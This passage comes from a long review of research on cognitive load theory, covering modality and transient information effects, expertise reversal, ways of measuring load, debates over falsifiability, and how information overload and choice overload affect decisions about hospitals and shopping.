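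The rule about logical relations applies here too. In one experiment in Leahy, Chandler and Sweller's *When Auditory Presentations Should and Should not be a Component* (2003), the spoken and visual material made no sense separately, and people who heard part of it did better than people who read everything. In a second experiment, the spoken text was not essential and did not help.

But speech sometimes hindered learning even when the material met this condition. *Multimedia instructions and cognitive load theory* (Tabbers, Martens and van Merriënboer, 2004) compared spoken with written explanations, and the students who read the explanations scored higher.

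Leahy and Sweller (2011), in *Cognitive load theory, modality of presentation and the transient information effect*, found the same reversal with 24 primary school pupils in two groups. They attributed it to the length of the spoken explanations. Speech disappears once spoken, so a listener has to remember the beginning of an explanation while following the end. In the triangle solution, a listener who hears "180 minus 70" has to remember where the 70 came from, whereas a reader can look up one line. This hardly matters with two lines, but with a ten-line proof the listener would have to keep most of the earlier lines in memory, and would forget them.

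In their second experiment, Leahy and Sweller used much shorter text, and this time the pupils who listened did better than those who only read. The researchers call the harm from long speech the transient information effect.

Two dozen pupils is a very small sample, but the reversal also appeared in a later study. *Cognitive load theory and the effects of transient information* (Leahy and Sweller) used a lesson on reading a contour map. Long explanations again worked worse as speech than in writing. Short ones were expected to work better as speech, but at first they didn't. Leahy and Sweller reasoned that even the short version contained too much for a listener to process, and cut it further. After that, the short explanations worked better as speech, while the long ones still worked better in writing.

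The pattern has appeared more than once, but the researchers had to use trial and error to find the length at which speech starts to help. A teacher planning a half-minute narration can't use the theory to work out whether it is short enough for speech to help.

Control over pace may matter as much as length. One review in Noetel and colleagues' overview found that the advantage of speech disappears when students can work at their own speed. Someone who can pause and reread has less need to take in part of the information by ear. Speech is therefore a better choice for a lecture than for a website, where readers set the pace.

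Teachers can also make long speech easier to follow by breaking it into sections with pauses between them. Learners did 0.34 standard deviations better on average with segmented lessons and reported less load. They also spent much longer on them, so some of the gain may come from the extra time. The gain was about twice as large when the instructor chose the breaks (0.41) as when learners did (0.20), perhaps because beginners can't tell where one idea ends.

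### How large the effects are

Noetel and colleagues combined 29 reviews covering 1,189 studies and 78,177 participants. They found 11 design principles that improve learning, with an average gain of 0.38 standard deviations and a smaller average reduction in load of 0.22. When several reviews covered the same principle, they generally relied on the largest review.

| Design principle | Gain in learning | Reduction in load |
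| --- | --- | --- |
| Captions on second-language videos | 0.99 | no pooled figure |
| Related words and pictures close together in space or time | 0.74 | no pooled figure |
| Signals such as arrows and highlighting | 0.43 | 0.11 (32 results) |
| Speech in place of written text beside pictures | 0.38 | 0.62 (2 results) |
| Pleasant colours, or human features on objects | 0.35 | no pooled figure |
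| Segments in place of one long lesson | 0.34 | 0.23 (20 results) |
| Conversational language | 0.33 | 0.62 (4 results) |
| Removal of interesting but irrelevant details | 0.33 | no pooled figure |
| Animation in place of still pictures | 0.23 | no pooled figure |
| On-screen characters who teach | 0.19 | 0.13 (10 results) |
| Words both spoken and written | 0.15 | no pooled figure |

The evidence supports four principles for reducing load: signals, speech, segments and conversational language. Noetel and colleagues count on-screen characters as a fifth, but the margin of error for that estimate includes zero. For the other principles there is good evidence on learning but little on load, so load may still have changed.

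Six of the principles have no pooled figure for load, usually because few studies measured it in a way that reviewers could combine. For instance, a later review by Schroeder and Cenkci counted studies of integrated layouts and found that the studies tended to report lower load, but it did not calculate an average. Sweller and colleagues acknowledge that many of the experiments behind the theory's original effects did not try to measure load. If a layout that should reduce load improved learning, the researchers took that as support for the theory.

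Among the principles with figures for both load and learning, larger reductions in load don't correspond well to larger gains in learning. Conversational language and speech reduce load the most but improve learning only moderately, whereas you would expect them to improve it the most if lower load caused the extra learning. Those reductions are based on only two and four results, though, so the mismatch may be noise.

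The theory is better at predicting when layout matters. Across the reviews, good design helped much more with complex material (0.70) than with simple material (0.20), though that comparison uses only four pooled figures. It also helped more when the pace was fixed, as in a lecture (0.41), than when learners set it themselves (0.27). Both results are what you would expect if bad layouts do harm by overloading people.

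The gain from pleasant colours and from features like faces on enzymes is harder to reconcile with the theory, because such faces seem to be a clear case of extraneous load. Noetel and colleagues suggest that these features make learners more engaged, so that they put their spare capacity into germane processing. They may be right, but that kind of explanation can account for almost any addition that turns out to help.

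All of these figures are probably somewhat too high. Only one of the 29 reviews formally assessed the quality of the studies it included. A 2005 review put the gain from speech at 0.72. A larger review in 2012 put it at 0.38, or 0.20 after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. Mayer's summaries of his own laboratory's experiments had reported effects above 1. A newer meta-analysis of Mayer's studies from 1990 to 2022, described in Hendrick's *Which Multimedia Strategies Actually Improve Learning?*, puts the average at 0.37. Hendrick also quotes Mayer's 2024 request that researchers specify "for whom the principle applies".

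### When help gets in the way

The answer to Mayer's question follows from the design rule, because the rule depends on what a particular reader can understand. Someone who knows geometry well sees the 70° and the 110° in the triangle almost at once. For this person, the lines inside the angles, which saved the beginner a search, are as redundant as the sentences about blood flow. They are also hard to ignore, because they are in the middle of the diagram.

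In three experiments published in 1998, Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller studied trainees learning from diagrams of electrical circuits. Less experienced trainees learned best when the text was inside the diagram. As they gained experience, they came to learn best from the diagram with no text.

This was an early case of the expertise reversal effect. The effect connects two others that had looked like opposites, since a sentence that a person needs at first can become redundant as they learn. Later experiments by Kalyuga and others found a similar reversal for worked examples, as people who already know the procedure learn more by solving problems than by studying examples.

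The best overall estimate comes from a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, summarised in Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*. They pooled 176 effect sizes from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Students who knew little about the subject learned more with a lot of support than with little (d = 0.505, about half a standard deviation). Students who knew a lot did worse with more support, by almost as much (d = −0.428).

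Giving every student the same detailed help may therefore harm the strongest about as much as it helps the weakest. The effect was largest in higher education and smaller in languages and the humanities, and there are few studies in primary schools. Learning and the Brain stresses that there is no exact line between knowing little and knowing a lot. The results support reducing help as students learn, but they don't show when to reduce it.

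Noetel and colleagues came to a different conclusion. When they compared learners with high and low prior knowledge across the reviews, the design principles helped both groups equally, and they wrote that their analysis did not support expertise reversal. Individual reviews pointed both ways. In one, signals helped people with little knowledge and did slightly worse than nothing for people with a lot. In another, only the knowledgeable learners gained from animation. (The discussion in the overview lists these two reviews the other way round from its own summary of their results.)

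The two sets of findings contradict each other less than they seem to. Tetzlaff and colleagues collected studies that bear directly on expertise reversal and compared more support with less. Many of Noetel's principles concern other features of presentation, such as pleasant colours or a legend placed close to what it explains. Experts have no more reason than beginners to dislike these.

Noetel and colleagues also suggest that good teachers match the difficulty of a lesson to the class. Advanced material may contain as many new interacting elements for advanced students as easy material does for beginners, so a good layout should help both groups. The theory would predict a reversal only when knowledgeable people get material meant for beginners. But researchers who set out to study expertise reversal may choose materials likely to produce it, in which case Tetzlaff's averages would exaggerate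 how often it happens in ordinary classrooms.

### Overload or boredom

It is harder to explain why extra text harms experts than why it doesn't help them. An expert's intrinsic load is low, so working memory should have plenty of room for a few unnecessary sentences. If load impairs learning only above a sharp threshold, those sentences should make no difference.

A load theorist could reply that experts have to check the extra text against how they already think about the subject, which may be demanding if the two differ. Someone who solves the triangle in a single step, for example, has to break that step into two to follow the written solution. Or there may be no threshold, so that every extra element does some harm.

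The rival explanation is that extra text reduces experts' motivation rather than overloading them. Learning and the Brain draws it from self-determination theory, in which students are more motivated when they feel competent, feel connected to other people and have some control over what they do. Detailed guidance makes a beginner feel more competent, but it leaves a knowledgeable student with less control and nothing to do, so this student gets bored and stops paying attention.

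If boredom is the cause, the harm should be greatest in slow, easy lessons that students can't skip, and smaller for motivated students. If load is the cause, the harm should be greatest when the material is still fairly demanding for experts, and it should affect motivated students too. Test scores alone can't distinguish the boredom and load explanations, because both predict that knowledgeable students do worse with more help.

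There may also be several kinds of reversal with different causes. A review essay, *Educational Implications of Expertise Reversal Effects in Learning and Performance*, notes a similar pattern in sport. Novices perform well when they concentrate on technique and accuracy, but experts perform worse under those conditions and better when they have to be quick. The experts aren't given redundant information to read. Instead, thinking about each movement probably disrupts a skill that normally runs by itself.

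Whether the cause is load or boredom matters less to a page designer than to the theory, because both accounts suggest showing beginners the full explanation and letting people who know the subject hide it. Castro-Alonso and colleagues similarly suggest that novices may learn more when an instructor arranges the material for them, while students with more expertise may learn more when they arrange it themselves. Leaving the choice to readers works only if they can judge how much they know, and they often misjudge it. For example, Castro-Alonso and colleagues mention that ready-made pictures can make students overestimate how well they have understood a text.

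## Measuring cognitive load and testing the theory

To tell whether extra text overloads experts or bores them, researchers need a measure of load that doesn't depend on how much people learned. They have tried several, but each also reflects something other than load.

### Asking people how much effort they made

The most common measure is a single question, which the Dutch educational psychologist Fred Paas introduced in 1992. Students rate how much mental effort they put into a problem on a nine-point scale, from "very, very low" to "very, very high". Answering takes a few seconds and needs no equipment. Sweller considers the scale the most important work that Paas and van Merriënboer did in those years.

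Paas and his colleagues reported in 1994 that the ratings were reliable, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.90 in one study and 0.82 in another. Alpha is close to 1 when the same people give the higher ratings on every problem. Those are good figures, but alpha would be just as high if some students tended to choose high numbers. To show that the scale measures load, the researchers needed to compare it with some other sign of load, which they didn't do.

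Effort is different from difficulty. A student who finds a proof hopeless may give up, and would then report high difficulty but low effort. Later researchers often asked about difficulty but called the answer mental effort. They also used scales of 5, 7, 10 or 100 points, and most asked only once, at the end of the lesson.

Many studies combine the rating with the test score into a measure of efficiency, which Paas and van Merriënboer proposed in 1993:

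E = (P − R) / √2

P is a group's test score and R is its effort rating, both in standard deviations from the average for the whole experiment. A group that scores 0.5 above average with effort 0.5 below average gets 0.71. But a group that worked hard and learned a lot, one standard deviation above average on both, gets 0, the same as a group that did little and learned little, one below on both.

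The bigger problem is that nobody knows which rating means overload. In one study, the students who learned best gave an average rating of about 3 out of 7, while in another, the students who learned worst gave 2.5. The theory claims there is an absolute limit, but the ratings only show that one group reported more effort than another. Both groups may have been overloaded, or neither. A rating for the whole lesson also may not reflect ten seconds of overload in the middle of a proof.

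By 2010 there were at least 14 studies in which one group learned more than another but their ratings of cognitive load didn't differ. One was Paas's own 1992 study, in which students in different conditions reported the same effort during practice. Either load wasn't the reason for the difference in learning, or the scale didn't detect the difference in load.

### A scale for each kind of load

A single rating of mental effort combines the different loads. If one group reports less effort than another, its lesson may have been less distracting, or the students may have thought less about the subject. Some researchers therefore ask about each load separately. In 2009 Cierniak and colleagues asked students how difficult the content was (intrinsic load), how difficult it was to learn with the material (extraneous load), and how much they had concentrated (germane load).

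To answer these questions accurately, students must be able to tell where a difficulty comes from. A beginner struggling with a geometry proof has usually seen only one version of it, so they have little reason to blame the layout rather than the geometry.

The question about germane load is the least convincing. For *Distribution of Cognitive Load and Related Debates in Students*, Luján-Mora (2026) gave a questionnaire on the three loads to 60 students who had used an augmented-reality application for learning history. The students reported moderate intrinsic, low extraneous and high germane load, and Luján-Mora concludes from this that the application helps students build schemas. But a high germane score only means that students felt they were working to understand something. An absorbing application could give them that feeling without teaching them much history.

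Mayer (2009), in *Seeking a science of instruction*, is more optimistic. He separates unnecessary processing that the design causes, processing that the material requires, and processing that learners do because they want to make sense of the material. He cites an experiment he ran with Krista DeLeeuw in which different instruments detected the different kinds.

The way the researchers produced the differences is open to question, though. To make the material itself more demanding, they made the sentences more complicated but left the content the same, which sounds more like extraneous load. They identified the third kind of processing by comparing students who did well on a later test with students who did badly, so this part of the measure depended on the learning it was supposed to explain.

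### Reaction times, pupils and brain scans

Load can also be measured without relying on people's judgement. In a secondary-task experiment, people study a lesson while doing something simple, such as pressing a key whenever the background changes colour. If they react slowly, the lesson is probably taking up most of their capacity. Unlike a rating given afterwards, this measures load during the lesson.

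But researchers cannot tell from a slow reaction whether the student is thinking about the proof or hunting for a label. The extra task also uses some working memory, and a visual signal can draw the student's eyes away from a diagram. These problems may be why few learning researchers have used the method.

Pupils widen when people think harder, and a camera can record this continuously. But pupils also respond to light and excitement, and their response to mental work weakens with age. In 1994, Paas and van Merriënboer tried using variations in heart rate to measure load and judged them neither valid nor sensitive. Brain imaging may be the most promising method, since Jaeggi and colleagues found distinctive patterns of activity at high load in 2007. If such a pattern reliably marked the point where people run out of capacity, it would provide an absolute limit, which ratings don't, but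 it still wouldn't show whether the material or the layout had used up the capacity.

### Mental workload

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have a separate tradition of measurement. Their best-known instrument is the NASA Task Load Index, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, then their own effort, frustration and success. In the full version, they also choose which scale mattered more in each of the 15 possible pairs. These choices set each scale's weight in a total score between 0 and 100.

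The index measures mental workload, meaning how demanding a task is for the person doing it, whether or not they learn anything. A pilot who lands safely after an undemanding flight has done the job, but a student who finds an exercise just as undemanding may have learned nothing from it.

A high workload score is a warning in a cockpit, but it is ambiguous in a classroom, where the effort may have gone into understanding the subject. The score also includes frustration and time pressure, which can rise even when a person has no more to hold in mind. When new software lowers its users' scores, the designers know that the work feels easier, but not whether users remember more. Users may remember less if the software now does the thinking for them.

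### Inferring load from the result

Many experiments don't measure cognitive load separately but infer it from how much people learned. In 2010 Ton de Jong objected that this makes the theory very hard to refute, because researchers can call any extra load germane if students did better and extraneous if they did worse.

A 2007 experiment by Andrew Stull and Mayer shows how hard it is to tell extraneous load from germane load. Some students got a text with ready-made diagrams of how its ideas fitted together, while others had to draw the diagrams themselves. The students with ready-made diagrams learned more, and the researchers concluded that drawing had imposed extraneous load. But building a schema consists of working out how ideas fit together, so the drawing could equally have been germane processing that was too much for beginners. Kalyuga suggested in the same year that germane load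 which overloads people effectively becomes extraneous load. On that definition, no experiment could show that germane load harms learning.

The argument came up again when Bokhove (2026), in *Can we trust cognitive load theory?*, advised teachers to treat the theory only as a rule of thumb, partly because of the trouble with measuring load. He thinks it is hard to get concrete recommendations for teachers out of the theory without a direct measure. Ashman (2026), in *Christian Bokhove’s Cognitive Load Theory schtick*, replied that he had completed a doctorate on the theory without measuring load. Researchers can directly test the theory's predictions about which lessons will work better.

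Ashman is right that the theory's predictions can be tested without a rating scale for cognitive load. If novices learned complex algebra better by solving problems than by studying worked examples, that would count against the theory. Teachers also mostly want to know which lesson works. But better scores, including those from worked examples, don't show that a difference in load caused them.

Ashman also points out that measures of cognitive load exist, and cites evidence that self-reports tend to be more valid than physiological measures. He adds that anyone who rejects self-reports would also have to reject the research on the "big five" personality traits. This answers critics who object to self-reports in general, but not the more specific objections that students can't tell which kind of load they are experiencing, or that nobody knows which rating means overload.

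Researchers can also test the mechanism by measuring each student's working memory. If a design helps by reducing load, it should help students with the least capacity most. Only a few studies had done this by 2010, but their results fit this prediction. Lusk and colleagues found that lessons without breaks particularly harmed students with low working-memory capacity. Seufert and colleagues found that replacing written text with speech helped only students with low capacity, while the others did better when everything was visual. These results are better evidence for the mechanism than most of the rating studies, because a test of working memory doesn't depend on how the lesson went.

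### How germane load came and went

The idea of germane load came out of Sweller's 1996 sabbatical with van Merriënboer in the Netherlands, according to *How Much Complexity Can One Theory Take?*. They had in mind results like van Merriënboer's with varied examples, but the evidence for germane load was never very consistent. In a 1998 study of people learning to find faults in a distillery, those who practised on more varied problems did better on new ones but didn't report more effort.

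In 2005 Sweller and van Merriënboer were still calling for materials that would motivate students to take on more germane load. In 2010 Sweller stopped treating it as a separate kind of load. He explained in an online comment that journals had filled up with articles attributing the success of any new method to germane load, "rendering the theory unfalsifiable".

To his credit, Sweller accepted the critics' objection. His 2023 article gives a different reason, that researchers had found many effects of extraneous load and several of intrinsic load, but none of germane load. The two explanations are compatible if germane load only labelled existing results and never helped anyone predict a new one.

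Removing the label doesn't entirely solve the problem. If students learn more from varied examples, a load theorist can now say that the variety raised intrinsic load by giving them more to learn, and if they learn less, that it added extraneous load. Researchers can avoid this by counting the interacting elements before the experiment, as Sweller and Chandler did in 1994, though such counts are only estimates.

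### Do failed replications expand a theory?

In a 2023 article, Sweller defends the way the theory has changed. He distinguishes a direct replication, which repeats an experiment as closely as possible, from a conceptual one, which tests the same idea with different materials. A failed direct replication probably means that something was wrong with one of the experiments, but a failed conceptual replication may mean that the theory is missing a condition, and finding it improves the theory.

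The obvious objection is that any theory can survive if its supporters add a condition whenever it fails. Mayer's answer to de Jong was that conditions of this kind are a way of testing a theory, and in this case verified its predictions. That is true only if the condition goes on to predict something that researchers didn't already know. Most of Sweller's revisions pass this test to some degree:

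| What failed | Condition that Sweller added | What later experiments found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worked examples in geometry and physics | Readers must not have to split their attention | Examples worked once the layout changed |
| Moving text into some diagrams | Text and diagram must each need the other | Speech also helped only when the two needed each other |
| Speech in place of long written text | The speech must be short | Short speech helped, in one study only after a second cut |
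| Several effects, with easy material | The material must be complex for the learner | Effects shrank or reversed as learners gained knowledge |

The last row has the best record. Sweller recalls that he and his colleagues predicted from element interactivity that the effects would appear only with complex material, and that experiments then confirmed this. The same idea implies expertise reversal, which Tetzlaff's meta-analysis has since supported, though Noetel's overview did not.

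The condition on speech is a much weaker constraint, because researchers can adjust the materials until the expected result appears. Leahy and Sweller had to shorten their contour-map narration twice before it helped.

Bokhove sees a contradiction between the modality effect, which favours sound with pictures, and the transient information effect, which could count against sound. Ashman answers that the two effects depend on different ways of managing load. He is right that they are compatible, because the first concerns short speech and the second long speech. Bokhove still has a point, because either result fits the theory until someone can say beforehand what length of speech is too long.

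Pace may be a more useful condition, since a designer can know it in advance. Mayer approvingly cites a 2007 study by Harskamp and colleagues that found the benefit of speech in a real school setting where students controlled the pace. In a further experiment, the same team found that speech helped only the students who moved through the lesson quickly, more or less as if it were running by itself.

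The theory has assumed that a person's working-memory capacity is fairly stable, apart from the effect of what they know, but Sweller now suspects that mental effort depletes it and rest restores it. This could explain why people often learn more from sessions with gaps between them. It would also give researchers another quantity to adjust after a surprising result, unless they measure capacity before and after the lesson. Sweller says the effect still needs to be verified.

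### Short experiments and complex subjects

Cognitive load theory research compares well with the rest of educational psychology in experimental design. In *How Scientific Is Cognitive Load Theory Research*, Martella, Lawson and Robinson (2024) found 16 articles on the theory in leading journals from 2020 and 2023, and 13 of them reported experiments that randomly assigned people to groups. Only about 20% of the articles in an earlier review of educational psychology did so. The sample is small, but it supports Sweller's claim that the theory rests mainly on controlled trials.

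Even randomized experiments can be unrealistic. De Jong listed studies in which students watched a slide show for two and a half minutes or studied a text for five, often on a subject they hadn't chosen. They usually couldn't take notes. Someone doing the triangle problem at home can write down the 70° instead of keeping it in mind, so overload may be rarer in ordinary study than in the laboratory. Mayer agreed that the concern was legitimate but argued that laboratory and school studies complement each other, and noted that several of Sweller's studies used trainees in industry.

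Leppink (2020), in *Revisiting cognitive load theory*, questions whether the theory is useful at all in health education, where subjects such as medicine are complex. According to the theory, students should start with worked examples, move on to partly finished problems and only then solve problems alone. It also holds that practising recall does not help students when the content is complex. Leppink argues that studies of productive failure and of recall practice provide clear evidence against both claims.

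This matters because the theory should work best on complex material. Its supporters can attribute a failure with vocabulary lists to low element interactivity, but they can't explain a failure in medicine that way. However, a demonstration helped the Hong Kong first-years with their CT scans, and the two experiments by Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller favoured teaching first. Leppink's doubts are a good reason to test the recommendations in each subject, but probably not enough to drop them everywhere.

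### Knowledge we evolved to acquire

Sweller's last major revision came from reading another researcher's work, not from a failed experiment. Advocates of discovery learning had argued that school would be as easy as learning to speak if children learned the same way in both. Sweller found this plausible, but it didn't fit his results on worked examples. In 2006 two editors asked him to comment on an article by Geary, whose work he had largely ignored until then, and he was "astonished" by it.

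Geary uses the term biologically primary for knowledge that humans have evolved to acquire, such as a first language or how to recognise faces. Biologically secondary knowledge, such as reading and algebra, is what a culture has come to need and has to teach. Sweller concluded that school is hard because it teaches biologically secondary knowledge.

Bokhove objects that the distinction between primary and secondary knowledge is circular, because researchers call knowledge primary if people learn it easily, then explain the ease by saying it is primary. Ashman replies that the criterion is where knowledge appears, not how easily people learn it. Primary knowledge should appear in every human society, and secondary knowledge only in societies with some connection to the place where it was invented. Every society has speech, but writing is only about 5,000 years old, and alphabetic writing seems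 to have arisen just once.

That answer works well for speech and writing, because anyone can check whether a society has writing without asking how hard it is to learn. It works less well for general thinking skills, such as knowing how to approach an unfamiliar problem. Sweller argues that these skills are so important that they are probably primary and therefore don't need teaching. But a skill can be important without being universal, as reading is.

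Bokhove also complains that some publications conclude from a lack of evidence that such skills can't be taught. Ashman objects that Bokhove doesn't name the publications, and guesses that he means a 2014 paper by André Tricot and Sweller. Sweller does write that attempts to teach general thinking skills have been unsuccessful, so Bokhove's complaint has some basis. A lack of evidence is a fair reason for a school to spend its time on something else, but it is a weaker reason to think that people have evolved to acquire these skills without being taught.

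Ashman accepts that Geary's theory is controversial and that the two categories overlap, since reading depends on speech. The distinction also hasn't produced experiments like those on layout, where researchers could move a sentence and see the effect. It was an explanation for a contrast everybody already knew about. The experiments on worked examples and layout don't depend on it, because they used material that schools or employers would have to teach anyway.

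## How the amount of information affects choices

The experiments so far tested what people knew after a lesson, but designers of shops, forms and websites often use cognitive load theory to help people choose. A student who works through the triangle problem should be able to solve a similar one next week, whereas someone choosing a hospital for a knee operation only has to weigh the facts once and can then forget them.

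Part of cognitive load theory also applies to choices. Someone making a choice has the same small working memory as a student, and wastes some of it if the prices are on one page and the quality ratings on another. Existing knowledge helps too, since someone who buys coffee every week doesn't have to work out what a dark roast is. But someone making a choice isn't trying to build a schema, so it makes little sense to ask whether the page leaves enough capacity for learning. A shopper may also buy the right product after ignoring half of the label, whereas a student who skips half of a proof hasn't understood it.

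A good result is also harder to define. Some researchers measure whether people buy anything, and others measure how satisfied they are afterwards. Researchers who want to judge the decision itself usually have to say which option was best, and the person choosing may disagree.

### Information overload

The consumer researcher Jacob Jacoby and his colleagues measured the information facing a shopper by multiplying the number of brands by the number of facts about each. *Brand Choice Behavior as a Function of Information Load* (Jacoby, 1974) varied both numbers in an experiment with 192 housewives. The results tended to confirm that consumers can use only a limited amount of information effectively.

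Critics soon disputed this. Someone who picks at random gets the best of 4 brands a quarter of the time, but the best of 16 only about 6% of the time, so a success rate that falls as brands are added doesn't prove that anyone was overloaded. J. Edward Russo reanalysed data from an earlier experiment by Jacoby's team and concluded that more information had been better for the participants.

Multiplying brands by facts also ignores how people compare things. Suppose you choose between hospitals on quality and cost. To compare two of them you need four facts, plus a view of how much extra quality is worth to you. You can then forget the worse hospital and compare the better one with the next on the list. More hospitals make this take longer, but you never have to weigh more than five things at once. Each new aspect, however, adds two facts and another trade-off to every comparison:

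| Hospitals | Aspects of each | Facts on the page | Items to weigh when comparing two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 12 | 2 | 24 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 | 23 |

Jacoby's measure gives the last two pages the same load, but by this rough count, cognitive load theory would predict trouble only with the last one. In a 1982 study by Naresh Malhotra, consumers did complain of too much information when he added attributes but not when he added options, though this describes how the task felt.

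Later researchers measured information by entropy, which depends on how much the options differ. If eight phones all have the same battery life, that attribute carries no information. If half last 10 hours and half last 20, it carries one bit, and with four equally common battery lives it carries two. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, report that this measure gave more reliable results, and that people made less informed choices as entropy rose. Perhaps people find it harder to choose when fewer options tie. Storage in working memory probably isn't the reason, because Miller's work suggests that its capacity isn't limited by the number of bits, and "15 hours" takes up no more room than "10 hours".

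People faced with 23 items don't weigh them all. They take the first option that is good enough, or rule out everything above a certain price and look only at the rest. By 1984 Jacoby himself had concluded that in most real situations people stop taking in information well before they are overloaded.

People don't always know how much information they need. Hibbard, Slovic and Jewett point out in *Informing Consumer Decisions in Health Care* that people can use only a few variables in a decision but often say they want more. They cite a study in which Paul Slovic asked horse-racing handicappers to predict winners from 5, 10, 20 and then 40 pieces of information. Collins reports in *Additional information* that the handicappers picked 17% of the winners in ten-horse races with either 5 or 40 pieces, but expected to pick 19% with 5 and over 30% with 40.

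The extra information made the handicappers worse at judging how good their predictions were. It did not make the predictions themselves any worse, so this isn't overload in Jacoby's sense. In a 1994 study by Davis and colleagues, people forecasting company earnings became more confident when they got extra information, even when it was redundant, and their forecasts became less accurate. Users' own reports are therefore a poor test of whether a fuller page helped them decide.

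### Leaner information about hospitals

Anyone who publishes a report on hospital quality has to decide what to include. *Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers* (2007) reports three experiments that Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues ran with 303 adults in 2006. In the first, people chose between three hospitals. Some saw five pieces of information about each, all on cost or quality, while others saw nine, some unrelated to either. People with the shorter list understood the cost and quality information better and more often chose a higher-quality hospital.

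The other two experiments changed how the information was presented. In one, more people chose higher-quality hospitals when the researchers made only the most important measure easier to evaluate. In the other, people understood more and chose better when a higher number always meant better care.

The gains were particularly large for people with low numeracy, meaning little skill with numbers, much as beginners gain most from a better layout. Someone who has to work out what a percentage means has less capacity left for comparing hospitals. According to a US survey cited in *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, about 40% of the population can't say what 1% of 1,000 is.

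It is hard to say which choice was "better" here because the best hospital was also the most expensive. A person who chose a cheaper one may have understood the page and wanted to save money. Showing only cost and quality also draws attention to quality, so some of the change in choices may come from emphasis and not from lower load. The comprehension scores are better evidence of lower load because they don't depend on what people want.

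A Dutch experiment found almost no effect of quantity. Zwijnenberg, Hendriks and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding and using comparative healthcare information*, randomly assigned 414 people, most of them over 55, to see 3, 7, 11 or 15 aspects of three hospitals that did hip and knee operations:

| | 3 aspects | 7 aspects | 11 aspects | 15 aspects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the best hospital | 97% | 97% | 97% | 99% |
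| Comprehension (0 to 5) | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Ease of choosing (−3 to 3) | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Usefulness of the information (7 to 28) | 21.5 | 22.8 | 22.6 | 21.8 |

Zwijnenberg and colleagues adjusted for factors such as age and literacy and found that people who saw seven aspects understood slightly less than people who saw three, but considered the information slightly more useful. They found neither difference for people who saw 11 or 15 aspects. Age and literacy affected comprehension more than the length of the list did.

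The researchers had designed the test so that one hospital was as good as or better than the others on essentially everything. Almost everyone chose it, so a shorter list could hardly have improved their choices. In cognitive load theory's terms, the Dutch page had many elements but little interactivity, because each row could be read by itself and none of them conflicted. In Peters's experiment, people had to weigh quality against cost. The theory predicts that presentation would matter more in Peters's experiment, and it did, but the two experiments differed in other ways, including which aspects they showed.

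Simpler information can also leave out what people need. *The effect of public reporting presentation on patients' decision making* describes an experimental survey in Yunnan, China, about reports on doctors' performance, including their use of antibiotics and injections. People who saw numbers had about 2.6 times the odds of spotting poorly performing doctors as people who saw star ratings, but the two groups did not differ in how well they identified good ones. People who saw disordered information had about half the odds of spotting poor performers.

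Star ratings take less effort to read, but they can hide differences between doctors with the same rating. Putting the information in order saves patients from searching and still keeps everything they might want to know. Food labels involve a similar choice between simplicity and detail. When shoppers couldn't see the full nutrition panel, they judged products more accurately from traffic-light symbols with figures for several nutrients than from a simple seal of approval.

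### Choice overload

Choice overload is the claim that adding options can make people less likely to choose anything, or less happy with what they choose. The best-known evidence is a 2000 study by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper. They set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store, sometimes with 6 jams and sometimes with 24. More customers came over when there were 24, but 30% of those who visited the small display bought jam, compared with 3% for the large one.

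In another experiment, people chose one chocolate from either 6 or 30. Those with 30 enjoyed choosing more, but found it more difficult and frustrating. They also liked their chocolate less (5.5 out of 7, against 6.3), and 12% of them took a box of chocolates instead of money as payment, compared with 48% of those with 6.

Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 63 comparisons from 50 published and unpublished experiments, with 5,036 participants. On average, offering more options had an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically zero. Scheibehenne had also repeated the jam study in a German supermarket with 504 customers and found no harm from the larger display. Attempts to find choice overload with chocolates and jelly beans also failed. Published experiments were more likely to show choice overload than unpublished ones, and early experiments more likely than later ones.

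An average effect of zero could mean that the number of options never matters, or that more options help some people and hinder others. The results varied more than chance would explain, although most of that variation came from a few experiments with very large effects in both directions. People who were familiar with the products or already knew what they wanted did better with more options. This is probably the closest parallel in shopping to the effect of prior knowledge on learning, since a person who wants dark chocolate with nuts can ignore most of the options.

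Another clue comes from experiments by Greifeneder, Scheibehenne and Kleber, who varied how many attributes described each product as well as the number of products. In this table, a positive figure means that people were less satisfied when they chose from 30 products than from 6:

| Product | Attributes described | Loss of satisfaction with more options (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- | --- |
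| Pencils | 1 | −0.12 |
| Pencils | 6 | 0.81 |
| MP3 players | 4 | −0.28 |
| MP3 players | 9 | 0.54 |

These experiments were small and used imaginary purchases, but the pattern is what one would expect from the number of items in each comparison. People can manage a long list of options if they have little to weigh about each one.

Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analysed 99 observations from 7,202 people and identified four factors that determine when more options do harm. Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, explain them:

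- Complexity of the options, such as whether one of them is clearly the best.
- Difficulty of the task, for example because time is short.
- Uncertainty about what one wants.
- The purpose, since people who are only browsing feel less pressure than people who have to buy.

The first three fit cognitive load theory fairly well. The last has more to do with what is at stake.

Zhang and Xu also explain why the experiments disagree. Most of them compare a small set of options with a large one. But satisfaction presumably rises with the number of options up to a point and then falls, in an upside-down U. Suppose it falls off equally on both sides of the peak, and an experimenter compares 6 options with 24. If the peak is at 10, people prefer the small set. If it is at 20, they prefer the large one, and if it is at 15, the experimenter finds no difference. Zhang and Xu argue that the pattern of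 conflicting results could only arise if the U exists and its peak moves with the circumstances.

This would also explain why Scheibehenne and colleagues found no curve when they plotted the effects against the number of options. But this explanation doesn't help a shop much unless someone can identify the peak for its customers.

Large field studies since then support some version of choice overload. UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers* reports an experiment on the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba with more than 1.6 million people who had asked about a product but not bought it. Each person got a message showing that product alone or with one, two or three similar ones. Messages with two products led to the most purchases, and those with three or four led to fewer.

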